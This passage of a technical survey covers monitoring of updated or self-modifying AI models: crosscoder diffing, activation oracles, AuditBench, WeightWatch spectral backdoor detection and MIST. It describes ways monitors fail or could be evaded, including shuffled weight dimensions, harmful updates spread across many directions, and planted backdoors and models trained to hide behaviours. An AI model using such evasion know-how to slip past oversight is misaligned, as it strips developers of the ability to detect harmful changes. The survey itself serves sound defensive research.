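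Minder and colleagues propose a check called *Latent Scaling* to test whether a feature that seems new was already in the old model. It finds the multiple, β, of the feature's direction that best explains the old model's activations, then does the same for the new model. The ratio ν = β_old / β_new is near 0 if the feature is new and near 1 if it is equally present in both models.

They also recommend training the crosscoder with a method called BatchTopK. It drops the penalty on lengths and keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of texts, up to an average of k per text. A split feature now takes up two places instead of one, so training favours the single shared feature. The table shows how many features each kind of crosscoder labelled as new, and how many of those labels were false because ν was above 0.6.

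| Comparison | New, with penalty | False | New, with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before and after chat training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after chat training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, before and after chat training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

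BatchTopK removes most false alarms, but in the last two rows it raises no alarms. Earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, so there may have been few new features to find. The update could still be harmful. If a model already represents deception, a search for new features could miss an update that makes it deceive people more often. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning.

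Crosscoders also miss much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues fed the original Gemma model's activations into the later layers of the chat version and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Adding all of the crosscoder's features closed 59% of that gap over full responses. Adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

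### Handing the differences to an AI investigator

Someone still has to work out what a list of words or features means, and an AI agent can do this faster than a person. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested GPT-5 as an investigator. GPT-5 received the predicted words and the steered answers, formed hypotheses about the fine-tuning, and in some trials checked them by sending prompts to both versions of the model.

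The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with planted changes, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as incorrect advice on baking cakes. Six gave bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a guessing game around a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. A second AI model, which had the right answer, graded each of the investigator's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

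| Investigator | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, considering that the chat-only investigator could send ten times as many prompts. But in most cases, even the best investigator scored below 4. It might report that an update was about baking without discovering which baking facts the model now gets wrong, and a monitor deciding whether to allow the update would need that detail.

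### Asking a model about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, in which it had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, classify a text from its activations, or predict the words before or after the text.

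To insert activations v into the oracle's own activations h, they use:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any source fit without further adjustment, including differences between two models. But it discards the size of the difference. The oracle might describe a tiny change and an enormous one the same way, so a monitor would need to measure the size separately.

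Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on six models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They gave the oracle the activation differences and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigator then used the answer to guess the subject of the fine-tuning. The guesses received an average grade of about 2 out of 5, which was enough to name the subject. Steering and word prediction did equally well but needed tuning for each case, and investigators without access to the internals did slightly worse. A higher grade may not have been possible, since most of the models behaved normally outside their subject.

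The oracles often give wrong answers with no indication of uncertainty. In another test, the fine-tuned models had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle had to answer questions using activations from a text that contained only a person's name. The open-weight oracles got about 14% right, and one based on Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. A monitor that already has the text would learn nothing from such an answer.

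It's unclear whether retraining the oracle for every version would help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B with otherwise identical oracles trained on activations from copies fine-tuned to keep a word secret, and describes blind spots for particular concepts.

### Do internals help a good investigator?

An investigator that only chats with a model is a weak baseline if there are better ways to question it. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools on 56 fine-tuned models that had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They had also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and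 succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. This tool used a second AI model to write varied text openings, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the target had learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the target had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

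Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator might neglect a tool, mistake noise for a signal, or see the right evidence but not form a hypothesis from it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that activation oracles have not yet given investigators a clear advantage.

This is weaker evidence against diffing than it may appear, because the internal tools in *AuditBench* examined only one model. With no earlier version for comparison, they had to pick out a planted behaviour from everything else the model does. But the result shows that a fair test of diffing should include an investigator that questions both versions with the best prompting tools available, and fifty prompts from GPT-5 may not meet that standard.

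### Narrow changes and broad training

Planted changes could be unusually easy to find. To see how much the trace depends on narrow training, Minder, Dumas and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data for models trained on false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no investigator's average score was above 2. The models also sometimes learned the false facts less thoroughly, so the trace may have weakened partly because the change itself was smaller.

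Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The researchers also compared models from before chat training with versions that had gone through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning. Investigators could identify the narrow fine-tuning about as well as before, even though the chat training had changed the models in many more ways. A monitor could therefore detect a small, repetitive update but miss a much larger and more varied one.

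Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task is closer to how companies improve their models. The crosscoder table has only one reinforcement-learning comparison, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and showed no clearly new features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that audit results vary with how researchers implanted a behaviour, and that success on implanted behaviours may or may not carry over to naturally occurring ones. A system that selects its own training data could make a change harder to find just by including enough ordinary text, even if nothing in the process was meant to hide it.

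### Comparing different architectures

Subtraction only works if the two lists of activations match. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations at each point where DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so subtracting one list from the other doesn't make sense. A monitor would face a similar problem if a system added layers or widened existing ones. Even in lists of the same length, the same position may have different meanings if the models were trained separately.

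Crosscoders can get around this because they learn a separate set of directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to compare GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match up the tokens. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", their procedure pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". The procedure succeeded on about 99% of 1,000 test texts.

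A *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each of the two models it compares and shares the other 90%. The features reserved for one model cannot help reconstruct the other, so training is less likely to force every difference into a shared feature. On artificial data whose true features were known, this design recovered more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms.

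On the real models, the researchers found a feature in Qwen associated with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer instead of the usual refusal. In GPT-OSS, they found a feature that controls refusals over copyright, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

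Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs. The main Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of three runs that differed only in their random starting point. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for initial screening, then testing whether each feature affects behaviour.

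This method may be less suitable for a system that restructures itself. The models in these comparisons came from different companies, whereas a restructured system would probably share most of its features with its predecessor. In preliminary trials on similarly close pairs, models before and after fine-tuning, the method did not isolate the differences well. A successor with a new architecture but mostly inherited knowledge could combine this difficulty with that of comparing different architectures.

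### What a comparison costs

Jiralerspong and Bricken spent about 24 hours collecting activations for each pair of models on three H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Training one crosscoder took another 24 hours on a single H100. Together, the two steps use about 96 chip-hours and take two days if run one after the other, excluding preliminary experiments. Describing the features then took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1. The models had only 8 to 20 billion parameters, and collecting activations from a larger model would take more computation because it has to process the same 100 million tokens.

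Subtraction takes far less compute. It uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 in total, while the crosscoder used 2,000 times as many, although interpreting the result of subtraction takes extra work. Most of the compute for an activation oracle goes into training it. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours of H100 time to train one for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a model with 70 billion parameters. They then used each oracle on fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining it.

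A developer could therefore subtract activations after every update and train a crosscoder only occasionally. But if a system fine-tunes itself every few hours, a comparison that takes two days would have to skip versions. It would show the combined effect of a dozen or more updates, and the monitor would have to work out which update caused any problem it found.

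## What does the spectrum of a model's weights show about its changes?

A developer can also compare two versions of a model by analysing the weight difference ΔW, without running either one or choosing any texts. This is difficult because ΔW is so large. It has almost 17 million entries for a single matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a language model has hundreds of matrices. One way to summarise ΔW is by its *spectrum*.

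The word "spectrum" has at least three meanings in AI research. The spectrum of a weight matrix is the list of its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions. The spectrum of a model's activations describes how they vary across inputs, and may provide a separate warning of a change. In signal processing, a spectrum is the frequency content of a sound or an image. Gupta (2026) points out in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* that frequency analysis is a poor fit for weights, because a weight matrix has no built-in axis along which a pattern could repeat. Singular values can be computed without such an axis.

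As with model diffing, the evidence on singular values comes from models that people fine-tuned.

### A two-by-two example

A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The 2×2 identity matrix leaves every input as it is. Suppose an update adds 0.3 to its lower-left entry (semicolons separate the rows):

W(before) = [1, 0; 0, 1]

W(after) = [1, 0; 0.3, 1]

ΔW = [0, 0; 0.3, 0]

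The update changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3). The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1).

*Singular value decomposition* finds this kind of pattern in a matrix of any size. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value σ. The term takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the output along u. In the example, only one term is nonzero, with v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and σ = 0.3. The *rank* of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, so this update has rank 1.

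The simplest summary of an update is its size relative to the weights it changed. The size of a matrix, ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The 2×2 identity matrix has size √2 and the update has size 0.3, so the relative change is 0.3/√2, or about 21%. That figure doesn't show that one of the two inputs is unaffected.

### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a detector called WeightWatch on the idea that the largest terms of ΔW correspond to the behaviours an update added. They give a simple case in which this has to be true. If training adjusts a matrix in response to only one input v, every adjustment is an output direction multiplied by vᵀ, so the total has rank 1 however many steps the training takes. Real training uses many inputs, but if many of them share an unusual phrase, that phrase could plausibly produce a few strong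 directions in ΔW.

In each layer, WeightWatch computes ΔW for the two matrices that write directly into the model's running activations, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. It keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each ΔW. While the model runs, WeightWatch compares every token's activations with each direction by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It stores the lowest and highest similarity so far for each direction. A value outside that range by more than 0.01 raises an alarm, and the range then widens to include it.

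In the small example, WeightWatch would monitor the direction (0, 1). The output for the input (1, 0) now has a similarity of 0.29 to that direction, up from 0. If the similarities for ordinary inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1, this raises an alarm. But the output for the input (0, 1), which the update doesn't affect, has a similarity of 1. If inputs like it are common, the normal range already extends to 1 and the update goes unnoticed. WeightWatch measures how far the activations point along a direction, not how much of that comes from the update, so it could miss an update that writes along a direction the model already uses heavily.

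Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on two kinds of altered model. Some had a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In these models, the behaviour was complying with harmful requests. In others, researchers had used *unlearning* to suppress knowledge of a topic, and the test was whether WeightWatch would flag questions about that topic. The normal ranges were based on conversations from public collections.

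| Planted change | Flagged by the end of the response | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning (5 models) | 67–100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (averages for 3 kinds of trigger) | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning (average of 5 models) | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning, Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning, hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
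| Unlearning, harmful content in general | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The headline figure for backdoors is 93% to 100%, but WeightWatch flagged only 67% of the responses in one of the nine setups, where any of three triggers ("2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI") could activate the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure rose only to 70% when they repeated the training with three invented words, although that model was also somewhat incoherent.

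The directions seem to matter more than the size of the change. For comparison, the researchers tried a detector that measured only the length of the activation difference between the two versions. On one model, it flagged 11.5% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 71.6% of harmful prompts without it. They think this is because safety training and the backdoor both change the activations, and in that model safety training changed them more. Looking at separate directions can distinguish these two causes, which a single length can't do.

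The results from checkpoints of the full fine-tuning runs are the most encouraging for monitoring a model as it changes. The backdoors took hold after about 250 training steps, but by step 100 WeightWatch already flagged every response to two of the three kinds of trigger and 71% to 85% of responses to the third. From step 300 it flagged all of them. However, it could do this only because the researchers typed in the triggers. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't detect the backdoor this way until somebody uses it.

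WeightWatch needs a copy of the earlier version, with its internal dimensions in the same order as the new model's. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the new weights alone, they caught every triggered response in two of five models but only 7% in another, with false alarms at nearly 10%. They note that an adversary could shuffle the new model's dimensions so that the two sets of weights no longer line up for subtraction, although the weight difference would then be suspiciously large.

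### Starting the count again after every update

The false-alarm rate depends on how many inputs have set the normal ranges. Suppose n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction. If the next input comes from the same mix, it has a 1/n chance of being the lowest of all n, and the same chance of being the highest. The direction therefore raises a false alarm with probability 2/n. With t directions, the probability is at most:

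P(false alarm on input n) ≤ 2t/n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound is 2,560/n. It gives no guarantee for the first 2,560 inputs and falls to 1% only after 256,000. The version in the experiments skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. It therefore has 2,320 ranges, and its bound falls to 1% only after 464,000 inputs.

Actual false alarms are much rarer than the simpler bound allows. After about 45,000 conversations, that bound is still 5.7%, while the measured rates for backdoored models were between 0.2% and 0.7%. One likely reason is that the bound adds up each direction's chance of raising a false alarm as if no two directions ever did so on the same input, but a strange input probably sets off many at once.

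When the model changes again, ΔW changes too, so the new directions have no ranges yet and the count of conversations, n, restarts. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the false-alarm rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, as the bound suggests. Scaling back from their measured rates, between 9% and 32% of ordinary inputs would still raise an alarm around the thousandth conversation after an update, and reaching 1% would take between 9,000 and 32,000 conversations. If a system updated itself every thousand conversations, its false-alarm rate would never fall below the level at the thousandth.

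A real trigger is also easiest to overlook during the noisy period. The range widens after each alarm, so a trigger that appears early raises one alarm, probably among hundreds of false ones, and may count as normal from then on.

A developer can set the ranges without waiting for users by replaying stored conversations through each new version before its release, though this takes computing time. The bound depends on later inputs coming from the same mix as the stored ones. If a system changes the tasks it takes on as well as its weights, the monitor will flag unfamiliar tasks along with unfamiliar behaviour.

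The developer also has to choose which earlier version to subtract. Suppose a system has made 30 updates since its last audit, and each added one strong direction to the same matrix. Subtracting the audited version gives a ΔW that contains all 30 directions, but WeightWatch keeps only the top 20. Subtracting the previous version isolates the latest update and leaves the other 29 unmonitored. Keeping a full set of directions for every update would mean monitoring 38,400 directions, and the bound would reach 1% only after 7.68 million inputs.

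### Size, breadth and surviving directions

WeightWatch watches for inputs that use particular directions. Other measures need no inputs and describe a whole update in a few numbers. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them to study how far fine-tuning preserves what a model had learned.

They use relative weight change, ρ = ‖ΔW‖/‖W(before)‖, for the size of an update. Their *Spectral Stability Index* measures whether the strongest directions of the old weights survive in the new ones. It compares the k strongest directions before and after, through the angles θᵢ between the two sets:

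SSI = average of cos²θᵢ over the k angles

They calculate this for the input and output directions, with k = 32, and take the mean. A value of 1 means both sets span the same space, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

The third measure, the *effective rank of adaptation*, estimates how many directions an update uses. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total for ΔW, then:

ERA = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / (largest possible rank)

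The 2×2 update has one nonzero singular value, so that value's share is 1, the numerator is 1 and ERA is 0.5. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have an ERA of about 0.0002, and an update whose singular values were all equal would have an ERA of 1.

A comparison using the weather model Aurora shows how the numbers behave. Both fine-tuned versions started from the same checkpoint, which had learned from data on a 0.25° grid. One kept that resolution and the other had to learn a finer grid. These are the values for the attention layers:

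| Measure | Same grid (0.25°) | Finer grid (0.1°) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 5.5% | 21.8% |
| Spectral Stability Index | 0.992 | 0.902 |
| Effective rank of adaptation | 0.150 | 0.528 |

The harder adaptation was larger, broader and more disruptive, but these three measures don't always rise together. When the image model DINOv3 learned to map crops from satellite images, its update was broad (0.763), yet the strongest old directions mostly survived (0.908). Turkoglu and colleagues also found that random updates as large as the real ones left the strongest directions far more intact, so the size of an update is a poor measure of stability.

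None of these numbers tracks performance closely. On another crop task, one satellite-image model reached 85.6% accuracy after an update larger than its original weights, with a stability index near 0.1. A second reached 84.3% after much smaller changes, with an index between 0.3 and 0.4. A monitor that saw only the weights would correctly judge that the first model's weights had changed far more drastically, even though the two models performed almost equally well on the task.

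There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions and examined matrices from randomly chosen layers. The largest singular values grew while the rest barely changed. They also report that the strongest directions before and after fine-tuning were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that fine-tuning thoroughly reorganised them.

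That second result may exaggerate the change. Si and colleagues compared each direction before fine-tuning with the direction of the same rank afterwards. If fine-tuning left the top two directions intact but made the second slightly stronger than the first, they would swap ranks. Each comparison would then give a similarity of 0, although the model still had both directions. A stability index over the top two would correctly be 1. A monitor that compares directions by rank could therefore report a large change when only the order had changed.

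### Ancestry

Another measure describes the shape of the full spectrum of each version's weights, rather than of ΔW. In well-trained networks, a few squared singular values are usually far larger than the rest, a pattern known as a heavy tail. Researchers approximate the tail with a power law, in which the density of squared singular values λ falls off as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

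Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, estimate the exponent from the k largest of n values, arranged in ascending order, with k equal to half of n:

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), with i running from 1 to k

For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, k is 2 and the reference value is 2. The sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2), or about 2.08, so α is about 1.96. Multiplying every value by ten doesn't change α, because the formula uses only ratios. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change it either.

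A model's *spectral signature* is the set of these exponents for seven types of matrix in every layer. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues check whether the exponents rise and fall in the same order from layer to layer. When they matched each of 128 fine-tuned models to whichever of eight possible ancestors had the closest signature, the match was correct for 126 of them (98.4%). Computing the signature of a model with 7 billion parameters took less than six minutes on one graphics processor.

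The method works because the exponents change little after the initial training. In a separate comparison, six fine-tuned variants of Llama 2 had similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 to the original. The researchers also added random noise to every matrix, as large as the spread of the weights. The similarity was still 0.97, although the relative weight change would be about 100%. An unrelated model, the first LLaMA, scored 0.92, so the gap between a near-identical model and an unrelated one is small. Removing 70% of the weights, however, lowered the similarity to 0.40.

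The exponents do change slightly. Descendants of Llama 2 trained to write code formed a separate cluster from those trained to follow instructions. Within some model families, signatures also predicted differences in benchmark scores. But a monitor that relied on the exponents to detect fine-tuning would miss nearly all of it.

Spectral signatures could still be useful for the narrower question of whether a successor descends from the audited model. Reordering a model's dimensions doesn't change its signature, so if subtracting the two models' weights shows an enormous difference while the signature is unchanged, someone may have shuffled the dimensions to confuse a detector such as WeightWatch.

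### Can a spectrum separate a misaligned update from a benign one?

A spectral monitor would be far more valuable if it could show that an update was harmful, not just large or concentrated. Gupta works out conditions under which it could, in a manuscript that has not been peer-reviewed. A misaligned update here is one that gives the model an objective its developers did not intend.

Gupta treats ΔW as random noise plus a signal made up of a few terms. The squared singular values of a large random matrix fill a band with a predictable upper edge. A signal is visible only if it pushes at least one value past the edge. For a matrix with p rows and q columns (q no larger than p), let γ = q/p, and let θ be the strength of one direction of the signal relative to the noise. That direction stands out if:

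θ > √γ

If the signal's total strength τ is divided equally among r directions, each direction has strength τ/r. The signal is visible only if r is less than τ/√γ.

In a square matrix, γ is 1 and the edge of the noise is at 4 times the noise level. If a signal with a total strength of 4 lies in one direction, the theory puts the largest value at (1 + 4)(1 + 1/4) = 6.25 times the noise level, well above that edge. If eight directions share the same total equally, each has a strength of 0.5 and none stands out.

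This mathematics separates concentrated updates from diffuse ones. To connect it with misalignment, Gupta assumes that misaligned fine-tuning is concentrated and that benign fine-tuning of the same size is diffuse, but acknowledges that this is untested. The first half of the assumption has some support, because researchers have used a rank-1 update to produce *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

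The second half looks doubtful. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, harmless training on commonsense questions mainly raised the top few singular values. Low-rank fine-tuning, a popular way to save memory, makes every update concentrated whatever its purpose, so Gupta rules it out as a test. However, the updates to the satellite-image models were broad, with an average effective rank of 0.6 to 0.7 of the maximum. None of these studies makes the comparison the manuscript calls for, between a benign update and a misaligned one of the same size.

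Even if the assumption holds, the test needs a control, because comparing a model with its predecessor shows only that some fine-tuning took place. Gupta therefore calls for a second copy of the predecessor, trained by the same recipe on harmless data until its weights have moved equally far. For a system that rewrites its own weights, the operator of the monitor would have to train such a copy for every update. A system that knew about the test might also spread a harmful update over enough directions to stay below the threshold, and Gupta does not claim that the test is robust to this. For now, an update concentrated in a few directions is at most a reason to look more closely.

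### From directions to meaning

Singular values alone don't show what an update does. If the 0.3 in the small example moves from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, the only nonzero singular value of ΔW is still 0.3, but the update now shifts the output for (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Changing the entry to −0.3 also leaves the singular value at 0.3. An update that makes a model refuse more requests therefore has the same spectrum as its exact reverse, though a monitor should treat the two very differently.

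The directions carry more information, but they need interpreting. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this with chat versions of three open-weight models, OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then read ten conversations from each end and summarised them in ten words or fewer. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but for only one or two in each of the other models. The researchers checked this on 50 prompts that suited emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

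So a direction can point to a real habit that nobody had documented, but it can also mix unrelated topics. For one direction in Llama, the two most extreme conversations in the sample were about Chinese political doctrine, while the rest included programming, Japanese grammar and the First World War. The ten-word summary mentioned only that sentences broke off in the middle. A strong direction in the weights also may not be the one that drives the behaviour. Gupta cites experiments on emergent misalignment in which deleting one direction from the activations removed most of the bad behaviour. That direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with the one the update had added to the weights.

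A missing direction is ambiguous too. Political text made up about 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the political text had not changed the model's behaviour much. OLMo was also poor at maths despite training on plenty of maths examples, which is consistent with this. An outsider without the training data could not rule out that the behaviour lay outside the top 20 directions, or that the summary had left it out.

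Translating directions this way requires the right texts, which comparing weights was supposed to make unnecessary. The million conversations can only reveal behaviour that occurs somewhere among them. An auditor might have found the direction for a secret trigger and still have no text that shows what the direction does.

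## Which internal signals warn that a model is reorganising?

An alarm only has to flag the updates that need a closer look, preferably before the model's behaviour gets worse. It doesn't have to show what those updates did. Researchers have tested most of the candidate signals on small image classifiers or on language models that people fine-tuned. None of the experiments involves a system that modified itself.

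### Outliers in the activations

An attacker can give an image classifier a backdoor by adding mislabelled pictures to its training data. In one case, the added pictures showed cars with a single brown pixel, labelled "cat", and the network learned to classify most cars with that pixel as cats. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found that the poisoned pictures leave a trace in the spectrum of the network's activations.

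Their method first trains the network on all the data, including the poison. For every picture with a given label, it records the activations h in a late layer and subtracts their average, h̄. It then finds the direction v along which the activations vary most, and gives each picture x a score:

score(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores, 1.5 times the maximum number expected to be poisoned, and retrains the network from scratch. This works because the network can only learn to label the poisoned cars "cat" by relying on the pixel, so the pixel has a large effect on the activations. Adding the poisoned cars raised the largest singular value for "cat" from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next two rose by less than 16%.

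Tran and colleagues tested the method on a small residual network and CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures. The method removed all of them in nine of the 16 main trials and left 57 of 250 in the worst trial. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect in any of the 16.

The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only if the poisoned group stands out enough:

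‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The μ terms are the average activations of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the pictures are poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% are. An attacker can also avoid creating this gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned pictures whose activations resembled those of clean ones, and the spectral method found none of the poisoned pictures for most pairs of categories.

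A monitor could use this method to screen data that a system selects for its own training. But the method requires access to that data, and it compares examples that share a label, which ordinary text doesn't have.

### Comparing activations before and after an update

A newer method, MIST, needs no poisoned examples. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) compares the distribution of a network's activations before and after fine-tuning. The "spectrum" is a histogram of the values in one late layer, taken before the layer's final nonlinear step.

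In MIST, the defender first measures what a normal update looks like. They split trusted training data in half, train a network on one half and fine-tune it on the other. They then run clean test pictures through the network as it was before and after fine-tuning. For each category the network predicts, they make a histogram from each version and measure the distance between the two. Repeating this fifteen times gives an average distance for each category, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the distances vary together.

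For a new update with distances x, MIST calculates:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one category, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the benign average. If benign updates shift the histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then an update that shifts it by 0.18 is four standard deviations above the average and has a D² of 16. The alarm threshold for one category is about 10.8, which only 0.1% of benign updates should exceed if their shifts follow a bell curve.

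Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, with four image collections and eight kinds of backdoor attack. After a single update, MIST missed 34 of 320 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones. MIST caught every backdoored model trained on traffic signs but missed 23 of 80 trained on faces.

They then added one more clean update before the test, without measuring normal updates again. MIST missed 23 of the 320 backdoored models and flagged about 6 of the 40 clean ones. (Two columns in the paper's results table appear to be swapped, so these counts are based on its accuracy figures.) After just one extra update, ordinary changes had started to look suspicious. Pasini and colleagues leave longer sequences of updates as an open question.

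They did not test the method on language models, where it would be hard to apply. It trains 15 networks from scratch to learn what is normal, which is feasible for ResNet18 but not for a large language model. It also assumes that new data comes from the same task as the old, but a system that modifies itself may well take on new tasks.

Frequency features have even less support. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) extracts the frequency content of activations in a ResNet-50 image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, along with some simpler statistics. A second network with 1.3 million parameters uses these to predict whether the classifier has mislabelled a picture. The classifier's weights never change, so the study doesn't show whether these features can detect reorganisation.

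Arunan measures performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 50%. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. Removing one of the two frequency components raised the first score to 95.8%, although the two versions had trained for different lengths of time. The study includes no language models either.

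### The local learning coefficient

Models usually improve gradually during training, but some abilities appear over a relatively short stretch. Ideally, a monitor would detect such a transition without knowing in advance which ability to test. One candidate signal is the *local learning coefficient*, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the model's errors. Near any good setting of the weights there are others that are almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor:

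V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A low λ therefore means the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much.

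*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that λ is half the number of parameters in simple statistical models. Neural networks don't follow this rule, because many changes to their weights don't affect their outputs. In a network, λ is closer to a measure of how complex the current solution is, and it can change during training even though the number of weights stays the same.

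Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The usual estimate starts from a checkpoint and takes many small, random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the starting point. It then compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

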